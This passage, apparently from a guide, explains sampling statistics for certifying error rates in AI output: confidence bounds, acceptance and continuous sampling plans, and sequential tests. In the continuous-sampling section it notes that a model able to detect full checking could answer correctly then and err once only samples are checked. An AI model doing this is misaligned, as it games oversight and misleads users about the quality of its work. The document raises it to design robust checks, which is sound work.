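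A clean sample limits the error rate without measuring it. To measure it, the sample has to contain a good number of errors. When errors are rare and a sample contains x of them, the count typically varies by about √x from one sample to another. The 95% margin, as a fraction of the rate, is therefore about 1.96/√x. For a margin of 20% we need

$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

errors, and it takes about 96/p checks to find that many. This is 32 times the 3/p that a limit requires. If the true rate is 1%, the expert needs about 9,600 checks, or 45 person-years, to be able to say that the rate lies between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. Halving the margin to 10% would take 384 errors and four times the work.

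Comparing two systems also takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the probability falls to 23%. A user who only wants to know whether the output is good enough should therefore seek an upper limit on the error rate instead of measuring it.

### Driving and the limits of testing

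In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. They treated each mile as one trial and used the same formula as above. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so reaching 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

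| Distance needed to… | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| show, with no failures, that the rate is no higher than this | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| show that the cars are 20% better than this | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

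Measuring the death rate would take the same fleet about 400 years, assuming the cars kill about 96 people in that time. The cars would have to drive 215 billion miles to show a 5% improvement over human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety before release by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

A larger fleet would finish sooner, but it would still have to drive the same total distance. Ten thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but if the cars turned out to be dangerous, other road users would be harmed during the test.

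### Software that must almost never fail

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had reached a similar conclusion about software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Regulators wanted critical systems on civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, according to the paper, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

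In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system is this reliable would take three times as long, even if no copy failed.

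Engineers can lower a program's failure rate by fixing the faults they find, but progress slows because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli used published data on six programs to extend the downward trend in each program's failure rate to the required level. They calculated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach that level would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

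Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if an observer starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, a system that has run for any period without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. The observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives only one input a day in real use. If a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, the same test takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. But the tester must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Looking back at the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt was now whether the program that judges the results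 could be trusted.

They also objected to later authors who credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000. The 1993 paper gave no such number, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. Similarly, the lowest error rate that spot-checks can demonstrate depends on how long each check takes, so five-minute checks can demonstrate a much lower rate than eight-hour checks in the same total time.

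### Prior evidence

The calculations so far use only the test results. An assessor may also know how earlier versions performed or how carefully engineers built the system, and Bayesian methods can combine that knowledge with the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits the RAND calculation using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the method uses the most pessimistic starting distribution that fits this belief.

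Suppose an assessor wants to show that an error rate is at most p, and is 90% sure before any checks that it is at most p/10. In the worst case that fits this belief, the rate is either exactly p/10 or just above p, so the odds that it is within the limit start at 9 to 1. They must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. A run of n clean checks multiplies the odds by about e^(0.9np), so the assessor needs about 0.83/p checks. For a limit of 0.01%, this is 8,300 checks, compared with 30,000 without the prior belief. If the assessor is only 50% sure beforehand, the number rises to about 32,700, so the prior belief no longer reduces the number of checks.

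So the saving can be large, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a fairly high prior confidence could reduce the required test miles to a feasible number. But that confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who, after 1,000 hours without failure, gives a system an even chance of lasting a million. In the cases they worked out, this observer must have put the chance at 46% or more before the test began. A good record from earlier projects doesn't justify much confidence either. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the chance that the eleventh will also be sufficiently reliable is 11/12, or about 92%.

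An assessor might reasonably believe that some small programs have no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out that belief for self-driving software, because such software relies on imperfect machine learning. Another option is to release a system in stages and use evidence from each stage to support the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on such a scheme for cars, called "confidence bootstrapping".

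### Proof

A proof can cover a whole region of cases, leaving only the rest to be sampled. Ray and Thakkar (2026) combine proof and sampling for software in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* They point out that sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs to certify a failure rate of one in a billion. If a solver proves the program correct on all but a share w of the inputs it receives in use, the overall failure rate is w times the rate within that share. A tolerable overall rate of p therefore allows a rate of p/w within the share, and the number of clean runs needed falls to 3w/p.

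In one example, a solver proves that a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. Certifying an overall failure rate of at most 0.01% would then take about 170 runs without a failure on those inputs, compared with 30,000 across all inputs.

Formal proofs greatly reduce the number of checks only when they cover nearly all the findings. If 42% of a large body of findings had formal proofs, certifying an overall error rate of 1% would still take 173 error-free checks of the unproven findings, down from 299 with no proofs. If 98% had formal proofs, five checks would be enough.

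Both figures assume that the proofs are sound and establish what the findings claim. This assumption can fail, as in LeanReviewBench's example of a Lean version that omits a condition. If one formal proof in 1,000 has such a flaw, checking more of the unproved findings cannot bring the overall limit below about 0.1%. Showing that at most one proof in 1,000 is flawed would take about 3,000 clean checks. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

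### Arguments from structure

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli give the example of three separately written programs that vote on every output. Suppose each program receives one input per second and fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same input within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

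The argument therefore depends mostly on independence, which is hard to test. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the complete system would need. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) states more generally that when a system fails only if every component fails, and those failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the components gains nothing over testing the whole.

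Structure helps more when a rare failure develops in steps that testers can observe. If a one-in-a-million event requires six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the last, a tester can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample and multiply the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. The method needs a score for how close an output came to the rare event, which seems hard to define for a wrong citation or a false lemma.

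The remaining option is to avoid depending on a very low error rate. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend making life-critical systems simple enough for formal proof and reliability modelling. Under British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure could support that figure, and any further safety has to come from separate protection systems.

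## How is a sample turned into a decision to accept or reject?

After computing a 95% upper bound on the error rate, the user still has to decide whether to rely on the output. In *acceptance sampling*, the user makes that decision by a rule fixed before checking starts. Dodge and Romig (1929) worked out such rules in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* for factories that mass-produced parts and couldn't afford to inspect every one.

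The user accepts or rejects the output in whole batches, called *lots*. Under an *acceptance plan (n, c)*, the user checks n findings picked at random from the lot and accepts the lot if at most c of them are wrong. In Dodge and Romig's worked example, an inspector tests 130 parts from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies the same method to batches of annotated data, where each annotation is either correct or incorrect.

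### The two risks

The *consumer's risk* is the probability that a bad lot passes, and the *producer's risk* is the probability that a good lot fails. To calculate them, the user has to choose which error rates count as bad and good. Documentation for the statistics program JMP defines the consumer's risk at the *rejectable quality level*, an error rate at which lots should nearly always fail. It defines the producer's risk at the *acceptable quality limit*, a lower rate at which lots should nearly always pass. In a spot-check, the rejectable quality level is the tolerable error rate.

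Michel Baudin writes in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) that most people misread the acceptable quality limit as the highest error rate that an accepted lot can have. Suppose a user checks five findings and accepts the lot if all five are correct. A lot with 1% errors passes 95% of the time, so this plan has an acceptable quality limit of 1%. But a lot with 10% errors still passes 59% of the time.

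The consumer's risk is also easy to misread as the share of delivered lots that will be bad. Dodge and Romig wrote that a buyer would prefer a promise that this share will be small, but they didn't offer one because the share depends on how many bad lots the producer submits.

### How clean-sample rules treat good output

A lot passes if at most c errors are found in n checks. If a share p of a large lot is wrong, the chance of passing is the sum in the Clopper–Pearson formula with c in place of x. The plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots this chance against p. The table gives points on the curves of two plans, both with a consumer's risk of 5% at an error rate of 1%.

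| True error rate | Chance of passing: 299 checks, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 3,140 checks, up to 22 errors allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.017% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 95% |
| 0.7% | 12% | 56% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

The 299-check plan is the clean-sample rule from the previous section. It protects the user, but it often rejects a producer's acceptable output. Output with half the tolerable error rate fails 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, output needs a true error rate of about 0.017%, or 1/58 of the tolerance.

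Under both plans, a lot passes exactly when the 95% upper bound on its error rate, calculated from the sample, is 1% or less. Finding no errors in 299 checks meets this condition, and so does finding 22 errors in 3,140. However, a lot with a true error rate of 0.5% is much more likely to pass with the larger sample.

*On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans* (Grubbs, 1949) sets out the general design problem of finding the smallest sample size n, and the matching limit c on errors allowed in the sample, that keep both risks within chosen limits. When errors are rare, the chance of passing depends almost entirely on c and on np, the expected number of errors in the sample. With c = 0, a lot passes 95% of the time if np is 0.051 and 5% of the time if np is 3.00. These values differ by a factor of 58, so a rule that allows no errors cannot separate error rates that are closer than that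 while keeping both risks at 5%. The ratio falls as c rises and first drops below 2 at c = 22, where the two values of np are 15.7 and 31.4. Separating an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% therefore takes about 3,140 checks (31.4 divided by 1%).

| Errors allowed | Checks needed for a 1% tolerance | Error rate that passes 95% of the time | Tolerance divided by that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
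| 0 | 299 | 0.017% | 58 |
| 1 | 473 | 0.075% | 13 |
| 2 | 628 | 0.13% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.25% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.36% | 2.7 |
| 22 | 3,140 | 0.50% | 2.0 |

At 8 hours a check, the plan in the last row takes almost 15 person-years, compared with 1.4 for the clean-sample rule. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the plan in the third row is enough, since it allows up to two errors in 628 checks and will accept the output 97% of the time. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.9% from one of 1% would take roughly 100,000 checks.

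A clean-sample rule therefore needs the fewest checks to certify output that is far better than the user requires. If the output is only somewhat better, the rule usually rejects it, so a rejection is weak evidence that the output was bad. A user who expects an error rate of 0.5% and can make only 299 checks will probably be unable to certify the output.

### Checking every finding in a rejected lot

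How much work a rejection creates depends on what is done with the rejected lot. In Dodge and Romig's procedure, known as *rectifying inspection*, inspectors check the rest of the lot and correct or replace every defective piece. Accepted lots go out with any defects the sample missed.

This produces a guarantee that no single sample can give. Suppose large lots arrive with an error rate p. Those that pass still have an error rate of about p, and those that fail leave with none, so the long-run average after inspection is p times the chance of passing. For a clean-sample rule this is

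$$\text{average outgoing error rate} = p\,(1-p)^n$$

The average error rate left after checking is low when p is low, because few errors come in, and also when p is high, because almost every lot fails and gets a full check. It peaks in between, at p = 1/(n + 1), where its derivative is zero. The peak is close to 1/(en), or 0.37/n, where e is 2.718. For 299 checks, the peak is about 0.12% and occurs when the incoming error rate is 0.33%. Dodge and Romig called this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*. The table shows how it arises for lots of 10,000 findings.

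| Error rate before inspection | Lots that pass | Average error rate afterwards | Average checks per lot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 74% | 0.07% | 2,800 |
| 0.33% | 37% | 0.12% | 6,400 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.11% | 7,800 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 9,500 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.005% | 9,980 |

The limit holds even if the incoming error rate p changes from lot to lot, because no value of p gives a higher expected error rate after inspection. But the limit applies to the average across lots. A lot that arrives with 0.33% errors and passes still has about 0.33% errors, almost three times the limit. The limit also assumes that the inspector never overlooks a defect, as Dodge and Romig (1941) state in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*. Expert checkers of AI output do make mistakes, which a later section covers.

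The last column of the table shows that a smaller sample can lead to more testing overall. Dodge and Romig's 1941 paper compares plans for inspecting lots of 1,000 parts. Each plan has a 10% chance of passing a lot that is 3% defective. Under normal conditions, 0.45% of the parts are defective. A plan that tests 75 parts and allows no defects sends 28.7% of normal lots to full inspection, for an average of 340 tests per lot. Testing 170 parts and allowing two defects sends only 4.2% to full inspection, and the average falls to 205. Larger samples add more tests than they prevent, and the average rises to 325 for a plan that tests 325 parts and allows six defects.

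The same thing happens with the 1% tolerance. For lots of 10,000 findings with a true error rate of 0.5%, the clean-sample rule leads to about 7,800 checks per lot and the 3,140-check plan to about 3,500. The clean-sample rule's additional checks lower the average error rate after inspection from 0.33% to 0.11%, but the user didn't need that improvement if 0.5% was already acceptable.

### A second sample for doubtful lots

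In *double sampling*, the inspector takes a second sample if the first gives a borderline result. In one of Dodge and Romig's 1941 plans, for lots of up to 500 pieces, the inspector first tests 55 pieces. The lot passes if none is defective and goes to full inspection if more than two are. If one or two are defective, the inspector tests another 65 pieces and accepts the lot if the two samples together contain no more than two defective pieces.

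Most good lots pass on the small first sample alone. If 0.4% of the pieces are defective, the inspector tests an average of about 72 pieces per lot, counting the lots that are inspected in full. The best single-sample plan with the same 1% average outgoing quality limit requires about 87. Dodge and Romig put the usual saving at more than 10%, and as much as 50% for large lots of good quality. They also warned that the interruption and extra handling of a second sample often make a single sample cheaper overall, and noticed that people like a plan with a "second chance".

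In a double sampling plan, the inspector fixes both sample sizes and both limits beforehand, and the consumer's risk already includes the chance of passing at the second attempt. It does not include the chance of passing on an unplanned sample drawn because the last one failed. A lot with 1% errors has a 5% chance of passing the 299-check plan once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The next section covers sequential tests, which allow a decision after every check.

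### Output that keeps coming

Some output has no natural lots, because each finding goes to a user as soon as the AI system produces it. Dodge's 1943 plan for conveyor belts, described in *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), suits this case. The inspector checks every unit until i units in a row are good, then checks only a fraction f of the units, chosen as they come. As soon as one of these is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every unit until i in a row are good again.

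If errors occur independently at a constant rate p, the periods of full checking last (1 − qⁱ)/(pqⁱ) units on average, where q = 1 − p, and the periods of sampling last 1/(fp). The average error rate after inspection is then

$$p \cdot \frac{(1-f)\,q^i}{f + (1-f)\,q^i}$$

With i = 300 and f = 10%, the long-run average share of findings still wrong after checking peaks at 0.37%, when about 0.7% of the incoming findings are wrong.

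Dodge's calculation assumed a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but a different one. In the worst case, every finding is correct while the inspector is checking all of them and wrong as soon as sampling begins. A 10% sample then lets nine errors through, on average, before it catches one. Each cycle has 300 correct findings followed by an average of ten wrong ones, nine of which reach the user, so the average error rate is 9/310, or 2.9%. Spacing the errors more widely can't raise this rate, because the sample would still let through nine on average before catching one.

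That is eight times Dodge's limit. An AI system is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident, but a model that can tell when someone is checking all its work could produce it. Smaller changes in quality would give a figure between 0.37% and 2.9%. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman changed what the inspector does after finding a defect and derived limits for the changed plans without assuming a constant defect rate.

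The main international standard for output that comes in lots is ISO 2859-1, which descends from the American military standard MIL-STD-105. ISO says it covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods. The current third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 edition in January. Vandenbemden (2026) wrote in *Quality Magazine* in April that ISO's editors had introduced several errors into the approved draft that needed correcting before publication, although ISO dates the publication to January. Anyone who uses the tables should look for a corrected version.

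The standard's *switching rules* adjust how strict inspection is based on the results of recent lots. A series of lots starts under normal inspection. If quality gets worse, the user changes to tightened inspection, and if it stays bad, stops accepting lots on the basis of samples. If quality is consistently good, the user may take smaller samples. The new edition adds the option of skipping inspection for randomly chosen lots.

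Under a fixed plan with a 5% consumer's risk, a producer who submits 100 bad lots in a row will get about five accepted. These switching rules would tighten or stop inspection long before the hundredth lot. ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and tells users to treat different processes separately. It seems sensible to count a new version of an AI model as a new process, which would mean starting again from normal inspection.

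### Mood's result and Deming's rule

In 1943, Alexander Mood showed that the sample can be useless for judging the rest of the lot. If each finding independently has the same known probability p of being wrong, the N − n unchecked findings contain p(N − n) errors on average, however many errors are found in the sample.

If a process with a known error rate of 0.5% produces findings in lots of 10,000, 22% of the lots pass the 299-check plan and 78% fail. The 9,701 unchecked findings in a lot contain 48.5 errors on average whether the lot passes or fails, so the plan has sorted the lots by luck. Fully checking the rejected lots would remove errors, but fully checking the same number of lots chosen at random would remove about as many.

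This is consistent with the upper bounds in the earlier sections, which require no knowledge of the process. A user who knows p has better information than the bound provides.

Mood's result also shows that sampling helps only if the number of wrong findings per lot has a variance above Np(1 − p), the value for independent errors. In that case, a bad sample is a sign that the rest of the lot is bad, and rejecting the lot makes sense. If the variance is lower, a bad sample is a good sign for the rest of the lot. In the extreme case where every lot contains exactly 50 errors, each error in the sample means one fewer among the unchecked findings.

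W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, drew a practical conclusion in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, which called acceptance sampling a waste of money. As Baudin explains, Deming's rule compares the error rate with a break-even point:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of checking one finding}}{\text{cost of accepting one wrong finding}}$$

An unchecked finding costs the user, on average, p times the damage from an error, and a checked one costs the price of the check. If p is below p\*, checking costs more on average than it saves, so the user should check nothing. If p is above p\*, the user should check everything. When p is known and constant, checking only some of the findings never costs less on average than the better of those two options. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls this the all-or-none rule and notes that it holds only under certain assumptions.

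Suppose a check takes 8 hours and the error rate is 0.5%. Checking everything is worthwhile only if an undetected error would do more harm than losing 1,600 hours of work. If a check takes five minutes, the threshold drops to about 17 hours. As Baudin points out, the harm from an accepted error is hard to estimate, because much of it is damage to the user's reputation.

Baudin also calculated how little a sample adds when the supplier has a long, excellent record. In his example, a factory receives 1,000 parts a day and has found three defects in the last million. With no inspection, the next delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. Testing 260 of the 1,000 parts and finding no defects raises that to 99.7%, and testing 760 raises it to 99.9%. Baudin concludes that a single defect from such a supplier is reason enough to suspect that something has changed there, and to inspect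 every part until the supplier has fixed the problem.

### When the error rate is unknown or unstable

Baudin's figures depend on the supplier performing as before, and Deming's rule requires a value for p. A user with a new AI system has no long record of its performance, so a small sample is the obvious way to get a first estimate. Lecture notes from the University of Rhode Island list a lack of information about the supplier's quality as one reason to sample.

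Sampling is also useful when the average error rate is known but the rate varies widely from lot to lot. Suppose each lot contains 10,000 findings. Nine lots in ten have an error rate of 0.1%, and the tenth has 5% because something in the AI system broke. A check costs 1 unit and an undetected error costs 100, so Deming's break-even rate is 1%. The average error rate is 0.59%, below the break-even rate, so a user who knows only the average would check nothing.

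| What the user does | Average cost per lot |
| --- | --- |
| Checks everything | 10,000 |
| Checks nothing | 5,900 |
| Checks 100, accepts with at most one error, otherwise checks the rest | 2,170 |
| Knows in advance which lots are bad and checks only those | 1,900 |

A hundred checks give most of the benefit of knowing which lots are bad, because 96% of the bad lots fail and 99.5% of the good ones pass. Deming's rule is still correct for each lot on its own, but the user needs the sample to find out which side of the break-even point a lot is on. Sampling works well in this example because the bad lots have fifty times the error rate of the good ones. If the error rates were 0.9% and 1.1%, the user couldn't tell the two kinds apart with a hundred checks, but would lose little by treating them alike.

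Dodge and Romig wrote in 1929 that if quality varied no more than chance would explain, "inspection could often be safely dispensed with". They also noted that people and machines fail from time to time, and output that is normally good then becomes bad, either gradually or all at once. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, likewise explains the restrictions built into the classical plans as protection against outliers. Mood's result is a good reason not to sample a stable process with a known error rate. An AI system's record is the evidence for whether it is such a process, but an update to the model or a change in the documents it reads can make the old record irrelevant.

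### A plan for a stream of extracted facts

A hypothetical AI system extracts 50,000 facts a week from company reports. An expert needs five minutes to check a fact against its source. The user will tolerate an error rate of 1%, and past checks suggest the usual rate is about 0.1%. Each week's output is treated as one batch, or "lot". When a lot fails, experts check every fact in it and correct the errors.

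Following Dodge and Romig, the user compares plans that have a consumer's risk of 5% and picks the one that needs the fewest checks in a normal week.

| Errors allowed | Facts in the sample | Chance that a normal week fails | Average checks in a normal week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 13,150 |
| 1 | 473 | 8.2% | 4,535 |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% | 1,905 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% | 1,170 |
| 4 | 913 | 0.25% | 1,035 |
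| 5 | 1,049 | 0.08% | 1,085 |

The best plan is to check 913 facts and accept the week if at most four are wrong. Checking the sample takes 76 hours, or 86 on average with the occasional full check. That is work for two or three experts. Under the clean-sample rule, checking the sample takes only 25 hours, but the rule rejects one normal week in four, and the resulting full checks raise the average to about 1,100 hours.

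If an update to the AI model raises the error rate to 2%, the next lot has less than a one in 10,000 chance of passing, so the user will almost certainly notice in the first week. If the update raises the rate only to 0.5%, the lot passes about half the time. The plan allows this because 0.5% is within the tolerance, but the user may still want to know about the increase. A simple switching rule would be to tighten inspection after two rejections in any five weeks. The probability of at least two rejections in a given five weeks is less than one in 10,000 at the usual error rate of 0.1%, and 79% at 0.5%.

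As long as the experts check every rejected lot in full, the long-run average error rate after inspection stays below 0.28%, whatever happens to the model. But a full check takes about 4,100 hours, or 2.4 person-years, and a team of three can't do that in a week. More realistically, the user would discard the lot and run the documents again with the earlier version of the model. The new output is a new lot and needs its own sample. If the user accepts it unchecked, the 0.28% limit no longer applies.

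The user also has to choose where one lot ends and the next begins. Dodge and Romig advised against combining batches made under different conditions. Suppose the update arrives on a Friday, after four days at 0.1%, and raises that day's error rate to 4%. The rate for the whole week is 0.88%, so accepting the week would be consistent with the 1% tolerance, even though one in 25 of Friday's facts is wrong. Closing the lot on Thursday evening and sampling Friday's 10,000 facts separately avoids this but requires one more sample.

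## Can checking stop early, or continue until the answer is clear?

If 5% of findings are wrong, a random sample of 59 will contain no errors about 5% of the time. But a producer who draws a new sample whenever one contains an error has a 63% chance of getting an error-free sample within 20 attempts. A reader who sees only that sample will calculate a 95% upper bound just under 5%, which is below the true error rate.

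Honest checkers can make a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose an expert finds one error in the first 59 checks and carries on to 93, where a total of one error still gives a 95% upper bound of 5%. If there are two errors by then, the expert carries on to 124, and so on. Each plan gives a valid bound on its own, but the combined procedure does not. The table assumes a true error rate of 5%.

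| Accept if the sample has | Chance under this plan alone | Chance of having accepted by this point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no errors in 59 checks | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| at most 1 in 93 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| at most 2 in 124 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| at most 3 in 153 | 4.9% | 10.6% |

The last column keeps rising. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who looks at an ordinary significance test after every observation is certain to get a false positive eventually.

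The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With four looks at 1.25% each, passing at the first look requires 86 clean checks instead of 59. If a producer wants 20 attempts, each gets 0.25% and requires 117 clean checks.

Stopping early to reject is harmless if the remaining checks can't change the decision. The fixed plan from the previous section allows 22 errors in 3,140 checks, so the expert can stop at the 23rd. If the true error rate is 2%, that happens after about 1,150 checks on average.

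### Wald's test

The sequential probability ratio test allows a decision after every check. Abraham Wald developed it while working on wartime quality control at Columbia University and set it out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes it as a rule for adding cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator sets the risk of each wrong choice beforehand.

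Suppose the user wants to accept output with a 0.5% error rate and reject output with a 1% rate, with a 5% risk of getting either wrong. The expert keeps a running score, which starts at zero and changes after each check by the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the verdict at a 1% error rate, divided by its probability at 0.5%:

$$\text{correct: } \ln\frac{0.990}{0.995} = -0.00504 \qquad \text{wrong: } \ln\frac{0.010}{0.005} = +0.693$$

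The expert accepts the output when the score falls to −2.94, rejects it when the score rises to +2.94, and otherwise checks another finding. The limits are plus and minus the logarithm of 19, which is 95% divided by 5%. The Auburn University lecture notes *Sequential Acceptance Testing* credit Wald and G. A. Barnard with deriving such limits from the two risks.

A ratio of 19 works because every sequence of verdicts that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as probable at an error rate of 0.5% as at 1%. If 95% of runs at the lower rate end in acceptance, then at most 95%/19, or 5%, of runs at the higher rate do.

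On a graph of errors found against checks made, the two limits become parallel lines. After n checks with d errors, the expert

$$\text{accepts if } d \le 0.00722\,n - 4.22, \qquad \text{rejects if } d \ge 0.00722\,n + 4.22$$

| Errors so far | Accept on reaching | Reject if they all came within the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 585 checks | – |
| 1 | 724 | – |
| 5 | 1,278 | 108 checks |
| 10 | 1,971 | 801 |
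| 20 | 3,357 | 2,187 |

The earliest acceptance is therefore after 585 checks without an error, and each error postpones acceptance by about 139 checks. The clean-sample rule needs only 299 checks for the same 1% tolerance, but it uses up all of its 5% risk at that one point. Output with a 1% error rate passes 585 checks without an error only 0.3% of the time, which leaves most of the 5% for later acceptances.

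Wald's approximation gives an average of about 1,710 checks if the true rate is 0.5% and 1,360 if it is 1%. The fixed plan has nearly the same risks and takes 3,140 checks. Wald's averages are a little too low because an error can push the score well past the upper limit. Correcting for this gives roughly 1,750 and 1,480, still close to half the fixed plan's size. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two risks needs fewer checks on average at either rate.

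Their result doesn't cover rates in between. At a true rate of 0.72%, the score tends to drift neither way, and the average run length rises to about 2,700. Some runs will be far longer than 3,140, which makes it hard to book referees in advance. ISO's (2017) standard for sequential plans therefore includes "curtailment values", which cap the length of a run. A cap that forces a decision changes the two risks, so the plan's design must account for it.

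The formulas treat verdicts as independent, which is nearly true of a random sample from a long list. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* allows sequential plans for an isolated lot if the lot is large and the expected share of bad items is well below 10%.

### Upper bounds that hold at every moment

With Wald's test, a user decides between two error rates chosen beforehand. A user who would rather have an upper bound on the error rate that stays valid whenever checking stops can use a *confidence sequence*. It gives a bound after each check, with at least a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct.

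*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs these sequences from imaginary gambling games. For each candidate error rate m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the next verdict, at odds that would be fair if the true rate were m. The gambler may change the size of the bet after every check but can't borrow. If the true rate is m, no strategy makes money on average, and by Jean Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. The user rules out every candidate rate for which the gambler has reached 20 units, so the chance of ever ruling out the true rate is at most 5%.

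Suppose a gambler thinks the true error rate is lower than the candidate rate of 1%. If he stakes all his money on "correct" each time, each correct finding multiplies it by 1/0.99, so it reaches 20 times the starting amount after 299 clean checks, but a single error leaves him with nothing. If he stakes half, he needs 595 clean checks, but an error only halves his money, and 138 more correct findings restore it. The half-stake game is equivalent to Wald's test of 0.5% against 1%, since each verdict multiplies the money by the inverse of the ratio in Wald's score. Wald's test needs 585 clean checks instead of 595 because its limit is 19 instead of 20.

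A more flexible gambler divides the starting money evenly among bets suited to each rate between zero and m. With this strategy, when errors are rare, the upper bound is a constant divided by the number of checks, as it is for a fixed-size sample.

| Errors found | Constant for a fixed sample size | Constant for a bound valid at every moment | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.51 | 50% |
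| 1 | 4.74 | 6.85 | 45% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.85 | 41% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 34% |
| 20 | 29.1 | 35.8 | 23% |

With this strategy, certifying an error rate below 1% takes about 450 checks without an error, instead of 299. But an expert who finds an error at check 290 can continue checking, and needs about 685 checks in total if no more errors turn up.

The width of a confidence interval from a fixed number of checks, n, generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. According to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the best possible rate for a confidence sequence after t checks is √(log log t / t). They treat the double logarithm as a constant because it grows so slowly. It is only about 5.2 when t is 10^80, the number of atoms in the universe. They also caution that the strategy with the best long-run rate isn't always the best in practice.

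For a fixed list, the odds have to change as checking proceeds. If the candidate is that D of the N findings are wrong, and the expert has found x errors in t checks, the fair probability of an error on the next draw is

$$\frac{D - x}{N - t}$$

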